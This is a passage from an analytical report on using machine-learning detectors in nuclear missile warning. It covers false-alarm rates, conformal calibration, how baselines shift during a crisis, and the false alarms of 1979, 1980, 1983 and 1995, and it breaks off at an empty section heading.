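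Methods described as independent of any signal model can also contain an assumption about the signal. Brennan, Vami and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection with event-level variables*, simulated a collider search that learns what background looks like at neighboring masses and then looks for a surplus of events within one range of masses. The search could reach the level of a discovery for several signals that a conventional search would miss. It brought no significant improvement for three other types of hypothetical particle, because their signals were not concentrated within one range. A missile detector that looks for many launches within ten minutes would have the same weakness against an attack spread over several hours.

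### What carries over to missile warning

The most relevant similarity is that LIGO's researchers, like missile-warning engineers, have abundant real background data that includes real instrument faults, and physics gives them a good description of a signal before they record one. The results on training apply best to questions that physics can answer, such as whether a hot object is a missile. They apply less well to attack assessment, because no equation predicts a war plan the way general relativity predicts the waveform of a black-hole merger.

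Physicists can also tolerate missing most of their signals. Krause and colleagues scored their detectors by dividing the detection rate by the square root of the false-alarm rate per event. A detector that catches half of the signals with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent scores 5, and so does one that catches 5 percent with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. A physicist with enough data might find the two equally useful, but a warning officer would not.

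In their sensitivity test, Cheng and colleagues mixed about 730 signal events with 527,580 background events, which is a one-sigma excess. Their selection keeps 0.05 percent of the background, or 264 events. To raise the excess to five sigma, it needs to keep about 81 of the signal events. A search could therefore claim a discovery after discarding 89 percent of the signal.

A large salvo would also give the warning system several chances to detect the attack. If a detector had an 11 percent chance of catching each missile, independent of the others, it would catch at least one in a salvo of 20 about 90 percent of the time. But the detector would probably miss missiles of the same design for the same reason, so the true figure could be much lower. A small first strike would give it few chances.

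Some of the physicists' methods also need many signal events to learn what the signal looks like. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025), a search of real collisions from the ATLAS detector, trained a classifier without labelling individual collisions. This works when two sets of data contain different shares of signal and are otherwise alike. Researchers must then validate the whole training procedure, as *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) points out, because the anomaly detector changes with the data. If a warning system used this method to compare a crisis with peacetime, the classifier would learn many differences besides the presence of an attack, because armies hold more exercises and move more forces in a crisis.

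LIGO's method of measuring false alarms would only partly work for missile detection. Shifting one satellite's data in time relative to another's would show how often unrelated instrument faults coincide. It would not show how often forest fires or satellite launches cause false alarms, because both satellites can record the same fire or rocket at the same moment. Requiring two sensors to agree removes most glitches for LIGO, but it can't remove real but harmless events such as these.

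Gravitational-wave researchers no longer depend on simulation alone, because by 2023 they had cataloged more than 90 signals that they could compare with their templates. Missile-warning engineers have no recordings of a nuclear attack. They would have to rely on experiments in which researchers leave certain simulated signals out of a detector's training and then test it on them. Because someone had to imagine those signals to simulate them, they may be easier to detect than signals nobody has thought of.

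The last difference is that an enemy, unlike a natural source, could try to disguise its signals. It could try to make an attack look ordinary, which would defeat an anomaly detector, or make it unlike the simulated attacks, which would defeat a classifier. Defenders can keep their simulations secret, although an enemy might guess that they feature its best-known missiles. But the enemy already knows some of the normal activity, because that includes its own launches. If a country regularly fired several missiles at once in exercises, those salvos would enter the archive, and an anomaly detector refitted every month would come to treat them as normal.

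An enemy could disguise its missiles only to a limited extent, because they would still have to reach the speed and direction needed to hit their targets. Hundreds of missiles flying toward North America would be hard to pass off as an exercise. An enemy might be able to disguise the first few launches that way, during the minutes when warning officers have to state their confidence.

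## False alarms in peacetime and in a crisis

Engineers can use real peacetime recordings to set the alarm threshold for a detector trained on normal activity or one trained on simulated attacks, so both can have the same measured false-alarm rate. However, different harmless events will set them off.

An anomaly detector reacts to harmless events that are absent from its training data, such as the first flight of a new space rocket, an unusually hot fire, or sunlight hitting clouds at an odd angle. Harmless events that resemble an attack can set off a classifier, such as an exercise in which several missiles take off together or a test flight that starts out toward a sensitive area. During the Soviet training launches of March 1980, for example, one missile briefly seemed able to reach Alaska.

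Once a new rocket has flown a few times, engineers can refit the model of normal activity so that the rocket counts as normal. Exercises can keep causing false alarms in a classifier trained on simulated attacks, because the tenth exercise salvo looks as much like an attack as the first. Engineers can add exercises to the classifier's non-attack examples, but it then becomes less likely to flag an attack that begins like an exercise.

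The designers of an anomaly detector can also decide which kinds of novelty to ignore. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* says that no statistical test can detect every departure from the background, and recommends building in assumptions that make a search less sensitive to noise and instrument failures. A warning team could leave out features that change mainly when a sensor malfunctions, but the detector would then miss any attack visible only in those features.

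### How rare a false attack alert has to be

Suppose a government will accept one false attack alert every ten years. A detector that examines 78,000 potential missile events a year will examine 780,000 in that time, so it can raise a false alarm on at most about 1.3 events per million.

Suppose also that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years and that the detector is almost certain to catch it. Over 1,000 years the detector would raise about 100 false alerts and one real one, so only about one alert in 100 would be real. An alert would have an even chance of being real only if the detector raised just one false alert in 1,000 years, or about 1.3 per 100 million events. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows how often nuclear attacks happen or what false-alarm rate a government would accept.

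False alerts can outnumber true ones even when the event is far more common than a missile attack. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 percent of hospital stays. The model caught 62 percent of cases but produced six false alerts for every true one.

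The base rate of attacks is probably higher in a crisis. Suppose half of all attacks would come during crises, and crises take up 1 percent of the time. There would then be one attack for every 20 years of crisis. If the false-alarm rate stayed at one every ten years, one crisis alert in three would be real. If the crisis made false alarms ten times as common, only about one in 21 would be real. The warning officer therefore needs to know how much the false-alarm rate rises in a crisis, and peacetime recordings cannot show that.

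### Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate

Statisticians have a method, conformal prediction, that turns any detector's score into a probability with a guarantee attached. The engineer sets aside n recordings of harmless events that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and scores them with the finished detector. A new event with score s then gets a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration events scoring at least s) / (n + 1)

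With 99 calibration events, a new event that outscores all but one of them has a p-value of 2/100, or 0.02. If the detector raises an alert whenever p is at or below a chosen level α, each harmless event triggers an alert with probability at most α.

The proof depends only on ranking. If the new event is harmless and comes from the same source as the n calibration events, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 99 calibration events, its chance of ranking in the top two is therefore 2 percent. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, stress that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. It holds equally well for a classifier's score.

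The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new harmless events would not change the probability of the data. In practice, new harmless events must resemble the old ones.

Even when the condition holds, a very low false-alarm rate requires a lot of data. With n calibration events, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in 780,000 requires at least 779,999 events, or ten years of recordings. With exactly that many, an event raises an alert only if it scores higher than every harmless event in those recordings, so a single unusual reflection could set the threshold for the whole system. Ten years of comparable recordings may not exist once the Space Force fields the new architecture that Albon describes.

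The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may not reassure someone who has only one set. In the ten-year example, about one calibration set in seven would give a true false-alarm rate more than twice the target. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90 percent, but it can make the detector less sensitive.

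Limiting false alarms does not guarantee that the detector catches anything. *RankShift* (2026) set a 5 percent limit on false alarms in logs from three computer systems and measured rates between 3.8 and 4.6 percent. At that setting the software detected every anomaly in one set of logs, 76 percent in another and 21 percent in the third.

A warning officer might prefer a limit on the share of alerts that are false. Statisticians can control that share too, but doing so is less useful when real attacks almost never happen. Every alert in a period without an attack is false, so the expected share of false alerts stays low only if most periods have no alerts, which again requires a very high threshold.

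### What a crisis does to the harmless data

In a crisis, armed forces may move mobile launchers to new sites, hold large exercises, fire conventional missiles and jam each other's signals, all within a few days. Each activity can cause false alarms in both kinds of detector.

| Activity in a crisis | Why an anomaly detector may raise an alert | Why a classifier may raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
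| Launches from dispersed sites | The archive has no launches from there | Simulated attacks may start from dispersed sites |
| Large exercises | More missiles than usual fly at once | Salvos resemble the start of an attack |
| Conventional missile fire | Launches become far more frequent | Many missiles climb together in one direction |
| Jamming and strikes on sensors | Readings are missing or distorted | Simulated attacks may begin with interference |

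The classifier has no special protection against false alarms in a crisis, because its real non-attack examples also come mostly from peacetime. Engineers can add simulated harmless crisis activity to those examples. But they would have to guess how an adversary's exercises differ from its attacks, and the false-alarm rate, like the detection rate, would then depend on a simulation.

Small changes in harmless data can greatly increase false alarms. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, stretched the scores of simulated background events by 25 percent after calibration. A threshold set to flag 5 percent of these events then flagged about 10 percent.

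The same change raises false alarms by a much larger factor at the low rates that missile warning needs. Suppose the scores of harmless events follow a bell curve and the threshold allows one false alarm in 780,000 events. Stretching the curve by 25 percent multiplies the false-alarm rate by about 65, so a system that gave one false alert every ten years would give six or seven a year.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof that the guarantee still holds, with a penalty, for many kinds of non-exchangeable data. Araz and Spannowsky describe one such penalty, which limits the extra false-alarm probability to the total-variation distance between the calibration data and the new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. A distance of one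 in 1,000 would permit up to 78 extra false alarms a year.

### Evidence from hospitals and earthquakes

No public source appears to give false-alarm rates for missile-warning software during a crisis, but hospitals had a comparable shock when COVID-19 arrived. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from a widely used AI sepsis-prediction system during the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

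Wong and colleagues did not measure how many of these alerts were wrong. The remaining patients were sicker on average, partly because hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct. Even so, the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. A warning crew could face the same pressure to switch off its detector during a crisis, when an attack is most likely.

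Japan's earthquake warning system is a closer parallel because it also has to sort out many events at once, and quickly. According to The Japan Times' *Steep rise seen in false earthquake warnings*, the authorities issued 73 warnings in the two months after the great earthquake of March 2011, and 64 percent were false alarms set off by aftershocks. The 73 warnings were four times as many as the system had issued between October 2007 and the earthquake, or roughly 80 times the earlier monthly rate.

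One difficulty was telling simultaneous aftershocks apart. *How to improve earthquake early warning for multiple simultaneous earthquakes* reports that Japan's meteorological agency introduced a new algorithm for this in December 2016 and issued its next inappropriate warning in January 2018. The agency needed more than five years and the recordings of a real disaster to introduce the algorithm. Missile-warning software could have similar trouble joining detections into tracks when dozens of missiles are in flight.

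### How far the wars of 2025 and 2026 moved the baseline

Iran's recent wars show how suddenly the number of launches can change. Early in the war of June 2025, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles a day, according to The Jerusalem Post. The next war began on February 28, 2026. By March 2, Iran had fired at least 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates and 97 at Kuwait, according to Forecast International (2026). Gulf News' *Iran's barrage was supposed to wreak havoc in Mideast* puts the total at 735 ballistic missiles in the first five days, an average of 147 a day.

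The size of this jump depends on the uncertain peacetime figures. The 735 missiles equal more than 11 years of launches at 65 real launches a year, or about four months at 180 a month.

In the earlier peacetime calculation, three launches would fall in the same ten-minute window by chance about once in 60,000 years. At 147 launches a day, that would happen in about 12 windows a day, even if Iran fired each missile independently. Salvos would make it more common.

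The launch rate then fell almost as suddenly. *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (Cicurel, 2026) reported on March 6 that launches had dropped by 90 percent since the start of the war. In the first five days of the June 2025 war, launches dropped by 82 percent. A baseline fitted to the first day of either war would have been far too high within a week.

*Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Iran also struck radar systems and satellite communications at American bases in five Gulf states. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, confirmed that key radars had been hit, according to *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'* (Novelly, 2026). He has also described persistent jamming of satellite communications and GPS, according to *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026). A detector that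 normally combines several sources would have to judge many new launches with some of its inputs missing.

Adding the wars' 147 real missiles a day to the usual 214 or so potential missile events would make about 40 percent of all events real. An alert that meant only "this is a missile" would then be much more trustworthy, but one that meant "this is a nuclear attack" would be less so, because there would be many more real missiles to mistake for a nuclear attack.

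A detector could use direction to help separate the two. Once it had a reliable trajectory, it could dismiss missiles flying from Iran to Kuwait because they are not heading for North America. A crisis between nuclear powers would be harder, because exercises and attacks could use the same missiles from the same bases. The Iranian wars show how far a baseline can move, but they don't provide an estimate of the false-alarm rate in that kind of crisis.

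### A separate baseline for each alert level

One remedy is to keep separate calibration sets for peacetime, heightened tension and war, and compare each new event only with harmless events from the same alert level. Statisticians call this Mondrian calibration. Araz and Spannowsky tested it on simulated events in six groups with different background levels. Harmless events should have an average p-value of about 0.5. With one pooled calibration set, the average ranged from 0.66 in one group to 0.33 in another, although the overall false-alarm rate looked correct. Separate calibration kept the average at 0.5 in every group.

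Separating the data by alert level leaves less data for each level. If only two weeks in the past decade counted as a crisis, the crisis set would contain about 3,000 events at the peacetime rate, and its smallest possible p-value would be about one in 3,000. In general, if the recordings for an alert level cover a certain length of time, the method cannot guarantee fewer than one false alarm in that length of time. With two weeks of crisis data, the lowest rate it can guarantee is one false alarm every two weeks, which is far too many for nuclear warning.

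The guarantee also holds only if whoever sets the alert level does so without looking at the detector's scores. That is hard to arrange because unusual launches are one reason to raise the alert level.

Official labels may not match what the sensors record, either. The White House declared Iran's missile capacity "functionally destroyed" on March 14, 2026, but launches were continuing ten days later, according to DW's *How well armed is Iran, and can it replenish missiles?* (2026). On the first day of a truce, 141 missiles and drones were still fired at Arab states, according to 961today, which cited a count by Anadolu Agency. A detector that returned to its peacetime baseline at either point would have switched too early.

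Recordings from past crises may also be a poor guide to the next one. Engineers could instead reweight the peacetime archive so that events resembling the present crisis count for more. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that reweighting cannot correct for conditions absent from the calibration data. It also becomes unstable when a few old events receive most of the weight.

For example, suppose crisis-like events make up one in 1,000 harmless events in peacetime and half of harmless events in a crisis. Each recorded crisis-like event then gets a weight of 500. Ten years of recordings contain 780,000 events, but only about 780 of them are crisis-like, so the smallest p-value that a new crisis-like event can receive is about one in 1,560.

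### Baselines that keep updating

The other remedy is to update the baseline as the data change. Some updating is necessary even in peacetime. Sodders reports that the Space Force expected new satellites, world events and geopolitical changes to increase the number of both real and false tracks. In computer security, *IDSForge* (2026) lists outdated models of normal traffic among the causes of high false-alarm rates. Supervised detectors must also account for changes in normal data, and *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) adds a test for such changes to one of them.

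The usual measures of accuracy can make an outdated baseline hard to notice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed three prediction models at two hospitals. At one hospital, all three models gave more false alerts over the years, even though they ranked patients by risk about as accurately as before. This was probably because staff were recording more observations per patient. A more sensitive satellite could similarly increase a missile detector's false alarms.

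*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) presents a detector designed to keep a chosen alarm rate as the data change. This is attractive for monitoring machines, but in missile warning, a detector can hold its alarm rate steady by learning to ignore an attack.

A simple updating rule raises the threshold after each alert and lowers it slightly after each event without one. To average one alert in 780,000 events, the upward step has to be 779,999 times the downward step. One false alarm would therefore make the detector less sensitive, and the threshold would take ten years without another alert to return to its old level. If the first missile of a real attack triggered the alert, the software would raise the threshold just as the rest of the missiles arrived.

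A baseline that averages recent activity has a different weakness, because it rises along with a gradual buildup. Suppose a detector raises an alert when the number of launches in a day is more than three times the average of the previous 30 days. A country then increases its exercise launches by 3 percent a day. Each day's total is only about 1.5 times the recent average, so the detector never raises an alert, even though after 90 days the country is launching 14 times as many missiles a day as at the start. With a fixed baseline, the same rule would have raised an alert on day 38. A country preparing for war might build up this slowly without trying to fool the detector.

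The same detector would also be less sensitive after a war. If the usual rate is six launches a day, the alert level is 18. If there were 735 launches over five days and the rate then returned to normal, the 30-day average would rise to about 30 and the alert level to nearly 90. For the next few weeks, a salvo of 80 missiles would not trigger an alert.

Araz and Spannowsky measured a similar effect by mixing signal events into their calibration data. When 5 percent of the calibration events were signals, a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of harmless events flagged only about 0.9 percent. This reduced false alarms but made real signals harder to detect.

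Engineers could require a person to approve each event before it enters the baseline. That would keep out Iranian salvos, because everyone knows within minutes that they are attacks. But it would not keep out the slow build-up, because each launch in it really is an exercise and the person would be right to approve it.

A better safeguard is to keep a fixed peacetime baseline alongside the updating one. The updating baseline would show whether today differs from last week, and the fixed one would show whether last week was already unusual. But in a crisis the fixed baseline would raise alerts almost constantly, so it could be used only to measure how far activity had moved from peacetime, not as an attack alarm.

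Software can also test whether the calibration still holds. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running score that starts at 1 and changes with each new p-value. One version multiplies the score by 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. As long as harmless data behave as before, the multiplier averages 1, and the score has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise it from 1 to 125. The crew would then know that the measured false-alarm rate no longer applied, but not whether the cause was an exercise, a damaged sensor or an attack.

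*Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even this test can miss a drastic change in the data, because the p-values can look exactly as they did before. A test that detects no change therefore doesn't prove that the peacetime false-alarm rate still holds.

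## Four historical false alarms as test cases

In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American command posts held about seven conference calls a day to evaluate warning data, based on Hart and Goldwater's counts. Of these calls, 147 concerned possible threats to North America. Every routine call began with a physical event that a sensor had detected or with a change to the sensors. Computers and communications equipment also produced false reports on their own. NORAD estimated that this happened two or three times a year, but had kept no records of these reports before June 1980.

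Two of the four cases that reached a threat assessment conference began with real objects, a rocket body about to fall out of orbit in October 1979 and Soviet training missiles in March 1980. The other two, in November 1979 and June 1980, began inside NORAD's computer system. Those two failures and two incidents in Russia, in 1983 and 1995, are among the best-known false alarms in missile warning. None involved machine learning, and nobody appears to have replayed the data through a modern detector, so what such a detector would have reported can only be inferred.

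### November 1979: exercise data in the live system

On November 9, 1979, the warning display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass missile attack. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning computers, which automatically sent it to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false.

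Engineers were using attack-simulation software to test the computers, and its output somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly what happened. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that story a distortion.

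The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the display. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

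The error entered during processing, after the data left the sensors. A detector connected directly to the satellites would have received nothing unusual, regardless of its training. A detector reading NORAD's processed data would have received the whole false attack, and would probably have raised an alert whether it had learned normal activity or simulated attacks. An anomaly detector would have flagged 1,400 missiles because nothing in the archive comes close to that number. A classifier trained on simulated attacks would probably have been even more confident, because its input was a simulated attack. If the same team had written the test scenario and the training examples, even the simulator's quirks would have matched.

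A classifier trained to tell real recordings from simulated ones, running on the live data, might have helped by labelling the attack as simulated. But a real mass attack would also look unlike any real recording, so the crew could not have dismissed the alert on that label alone.

NORAD chose a simpler remedy and moved its software testing to a separate site with its own computers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the cost at $16 million. NORAD had recommended a separate test computer before the incident, but the request failed for lack of funds.

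### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

Early on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the count quickly jumped to 200, and six minutes after the first false display, the screen showed 2,020 missiles supposedly reported by the early-warning radars. The Pentagon's display showed nothing for twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

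NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty circuit in the device that prepared these messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. The main computer was working properly, and NORAD's own screen showed no missiles.

*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) reports that officers recognized the attack as false within two or three minutes. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence expected of an attack, and different command posts had different numbers. Even so, bomber crews started their engines, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

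A detector connected to the sensors or to NORAD's main computer would not have raised an alert. An anomaly detector reading the messages that arrived at Strategic Air Command would almost certainly have raised one, because the count was normally zero. A classifier's response would have depended on its features. If it relied mainly on the number of missiles, it would have treated 2,020 as a mass attack. If it also checked whether the launches appeared in a plausible order, it would probably have given the messages a low score, for much the same reason the officers doubted them.

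Of the four incidents, this is the best case for sensor-health monitoring, provided the monitoring also covers communications equipment. The displays showed counts of 2, 200, 2,020 and 220, which suggested a fault. Only 15 of the counts from 1 to 9,999 consist entirely of zeros and twos, so a real attack would be very unlikely to produce that series.

However, somebody has to think to look for such a pattern. A monitor trained only on normal messages would have learned that the count is zero, so it would have flagged any other number as abnormal, whether it came from a bad chip or a real attack. To tell the two apart, it would have needed to compare the message with data from the main computer or the sensors.

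After June 3, engineers installed software to recognize a repeat of the error, but it did not immediately identify the fault when it recurred on June 6, and bomber crews started their engines again. GAO counts June 6 as a fifth threat assessment conference. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, and Budura's NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), both say the incident stayed below that level. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, so it would have been hard to collect examples for training a fault detector.

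NORAD eventually added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it. This check is an ordinary rule and needs no machine learning.

Hart and Goldwater were less sure that crews could cope if a real attack followed a burst of erroneous data. A correct alert about a bad chip could make it harder for crews to respond to such an attack.

### September 1983: sunlight and five missiles

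On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, one after another (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket plumes to the satellite's sensor. According to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, the warning passed the prescribed checks, and regulations required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to relay it. He thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, so he judged it a false alarm. Ground radars never detected any missiles.

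bidt credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. This may be too strong, since he had no authority to launch anything and Soviet planners had built their forces mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack. His reasoning is still useful for comparing detectors because the error entered at the sensor, where either kind of detector would have received it.

An anomaly detector that scored each flash separately might have raised no alert if its archive contained similar reflections, but it would probably have flagged the flashes as unusual if the archive had no such alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. A detector that scored patterns of flashes would have been more likely to raise an alert, because five apparent launches close together are rare. Petrov doubted the warning partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. The detector could not have used the low number as evidence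 of a false alarm, because it would score five launches as unusual and a hundred as more unusual.

Petrov relied on a belief about American war plans, and simulated attacks are built on beliefs of that kind. A classifier trained only on attacks with hundreds of missiles might have given the five reported missiles a low score, while one trained on salvos of random sizes would have been more likely to raise an alert. Training on random sizes makes a classifier better at detecting unfamiliar attacks, but in this case it would have weakened the best reason to doubt the alarm.

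Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years, and that sunlight or some other cause triggers a false report of five launches once in ten years. If one attack in 100 involves only five missiles, a report of five launches is 10,000 times as likely to be a false alarm as an attack. If one in five does, it is 500 times as likely. Doubt is reasonable in both cases because attacks are so rare, but the assumed war plan changes the odds by a factor of 20.

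Petrov's belief that a real attack would involve more than five missiles could have been wrong. An attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy command posts or blind sensors, and a classifier trained on huge salvos could miss them. bidt attributes Petrov's decision partly to empathy and political judgment, which machines lack. But engineers could easily program the inference from "only five missiles" to "probably not an attack", and the system would then also apply it to a real attack that began with five missiles.

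### January 1995: a real rocket

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it was larger than earlier research rockets from the same range, and its early flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, although accounts differ on how seriously Russian officials took it. After several minutes of tracking, it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

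The radar had correctly detected a real object, so the error was in interpreting it. An anomaly detector would probably have flagged the harmless rocket because it was unfamiliar, and a classifier trained on simulated submarine attacks would probably have flagged it because it resembled one.

The two detectors might have disagreed a few minutes later. López García's launch classifier became more accurate as a missile climbed, and a similar one could have lowered its attack score as the research rocket's path diverged from that of a missile aimed at Russia. An anomaly detector might have raised its score, because each new measurement would have been further evidence that the flight was unlike anything in its archive. But the crew would not have needed either detector by then, since an ordinary trajectory calculation shows where a rocket will land, and the most useful input would have been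 the missing notice.

### What independent sensors added

The table compares the probable responses if each detector had received the data containing the error.

| Incident | Where the error entered | What cleared it up | Anomaly detector | Classifier trained on simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Processing | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Alert | Very confident alert |
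| June 1980 | Messages to displays | Sensors showed no attack, and displays disagreed | Alert | Depends on its features |
| September 1983 | Sensor | Petrov's judgment, then no radar detection | Alert, unless it had learned similar reflections | Depends on the simulated salvo sizes |
| January 1995 | Interpretation | Further tracking | Alert | Alert at first, probably withdrawn later |

Neither learning normal activity nor learning simulated attacks would reliably have prevented these false alarms. In the two American cases, a separate source of data showed within minutes that there was no attack. In 1983, radar data later supported Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false.

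A second sensor is valuable because two independent systems rarely give false alarms at the same time. Suppose a satellite system and a radar network each report a false attack once a year, for unrelated reasons. Their false reports would fall within 30 minutes of each other roughly once in 8,760 years. If the crew relied on the satellites alone, a better detector that halved their false alarms would still leave one every two years.

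The calculation works only if the two reports also travel by separate routes. In 1980, the satellites and the newest radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four main command posts, while the other sensors reported only through NORAD. Officers at Strategic Air Command could therefore see that the satellites had detected nothing, but they received no data directly from the early-warning radars that had supposedly reported 2,020 missiles. If every sensor had reported only through NORAD's computer, the test scenario of November 1979 could have looked to the other command posts like an attack that both satellites and radars had confirmed.

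A second sensor's failure to detect anything is also stronger evidence against a large attack than against a small one. Working satellites would almost certainly detect an attack of 1,400 missiles, but they might miss a single missile. Podvig (2002) concluded in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that Russia's system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect single launches. If satellites detect single launches only half the time, the lack of a detection only halves the odds that a reported missile is real.

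War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* warns that requiring sensors to agree also lowers the chance of reporting a real event, a problem it says insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". The article is about sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but the same arithmetic applies to missiles. If two sensors each detect 95 percent of attacks independently, both will detect the same attack only about 90 percent of the time. Requiring agreement would not have helped in 1995, because a second sensor would have confirmed that the rocket was real.

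### Why four famous cases cannot rank the methods

All four incidents were false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alert would have been right every time. These cases make it look wise to doubt warnings, but doubt was a mistake at Pearl Harbor in 1941. Two radar operators there saw more than 50 aircraft approaching, checked their equipment and found no fault. Headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly, and the Japanese attack began within minutes.

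A detector at the sensor would have had nothing to detect in November 1979 and June 1980, but it might have helped in two less famous cases that began with real radar signals. On October 3, 1979, a falling rocket body caused a false alarm about a missile launch off the coast of Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom about it at four in the morning, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In 1960, an early-warning radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for missiles.

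The crews' success in the American cases depended partly on circumstances. Brown told Carter that the events of November 1979 were reassuring overall because people and separate sources of data had corrected the error. But according to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the result could have been worse if relations had been tense or a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. During a test, the satellites would have shown real launches while the computer showed an attack.

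Four cases are too few to show that a detector is reliable, because one that handled only half of such incidents correctly would still get all four right one time in sixteen. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 calls about possible threats, which would make a much better sample if the sensor data behind them still exist.

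## What an alert tells the warning officer

In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers saw a count of missiles on a screen and realized within minutes that it was wrong. A machine-learning detector would give officers a different kind of message to check. An officer learns from an anomaly alert that something is unusual and by how much, but not what it is or whether it is hostile. A classifier gives a category and a probability, which is easier to act on, but the probability can be very high even for an event unlike anything in the training data.

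### Two messages about the same launches

Suppose three missiles rise within 90 seconds from one patch of the North Pacific where no satellite has ever recorded a launch. The event and both alerts are invented.

| | Anomaly alert (invented) | Classifier alert (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Unusual activity, North Pacific, three tracks | Attack with submarine-launched missiles, North Pacific, three tracks |
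| Score | More unusual than all but 2 of 780,000 recorded harmless events | Probability of attack 99.99 percent |
| Other explanations | None given | No attack, 0.01 percent |

The anomaly score indicates how rarely a harmless event would look this unusual. At 78,000 potential missile events a year, that should happen about once every three years, as long as harmless events still resemble the recorded ones. But the officer can't tell from the score whether a navy is testing missiles in a new area or starting a war.

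The classifier's score depends partly on how common attacks were in its training data. If half the training cases were attacks but only one real event in a million is part of an attack, a score of 99.99 percent corresponds to a probability of about 1 percent. Showing the officer "99.99 percent" would exaggerate the danger, but an officer who saw only "1 percent" might dismiss an event that had raised the probability of an attack 10,000-fold. A better display would give both the strength of the evidence and the assumed base rate of attacks.

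The officer would have about three minutes on Blair's timeline, and less than two in a fictional scenario by Falcone and colleagues. The earlier false alarms suggest several things to check in that time:

- whether the hot spots move and brighten like rocket motors in the satellite images;
- whether a second satellite has detected them from another angle;
- whether a sensor or computer has reported a fault;
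- whether anyone announced a launch or an exercise;
- where the missiles could come down;
- whether other command posts have the same count.

An officer who receives a classifier alert for an attack on North America can start by checking whether the possible impact points include North America. But after reading the word "attack", the officer may look mainly for evidence that confirms it. An anomaly alert doesn't indicate what to check first, so the officer may lose time deciding what to look at.

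### Adding reasons to a score

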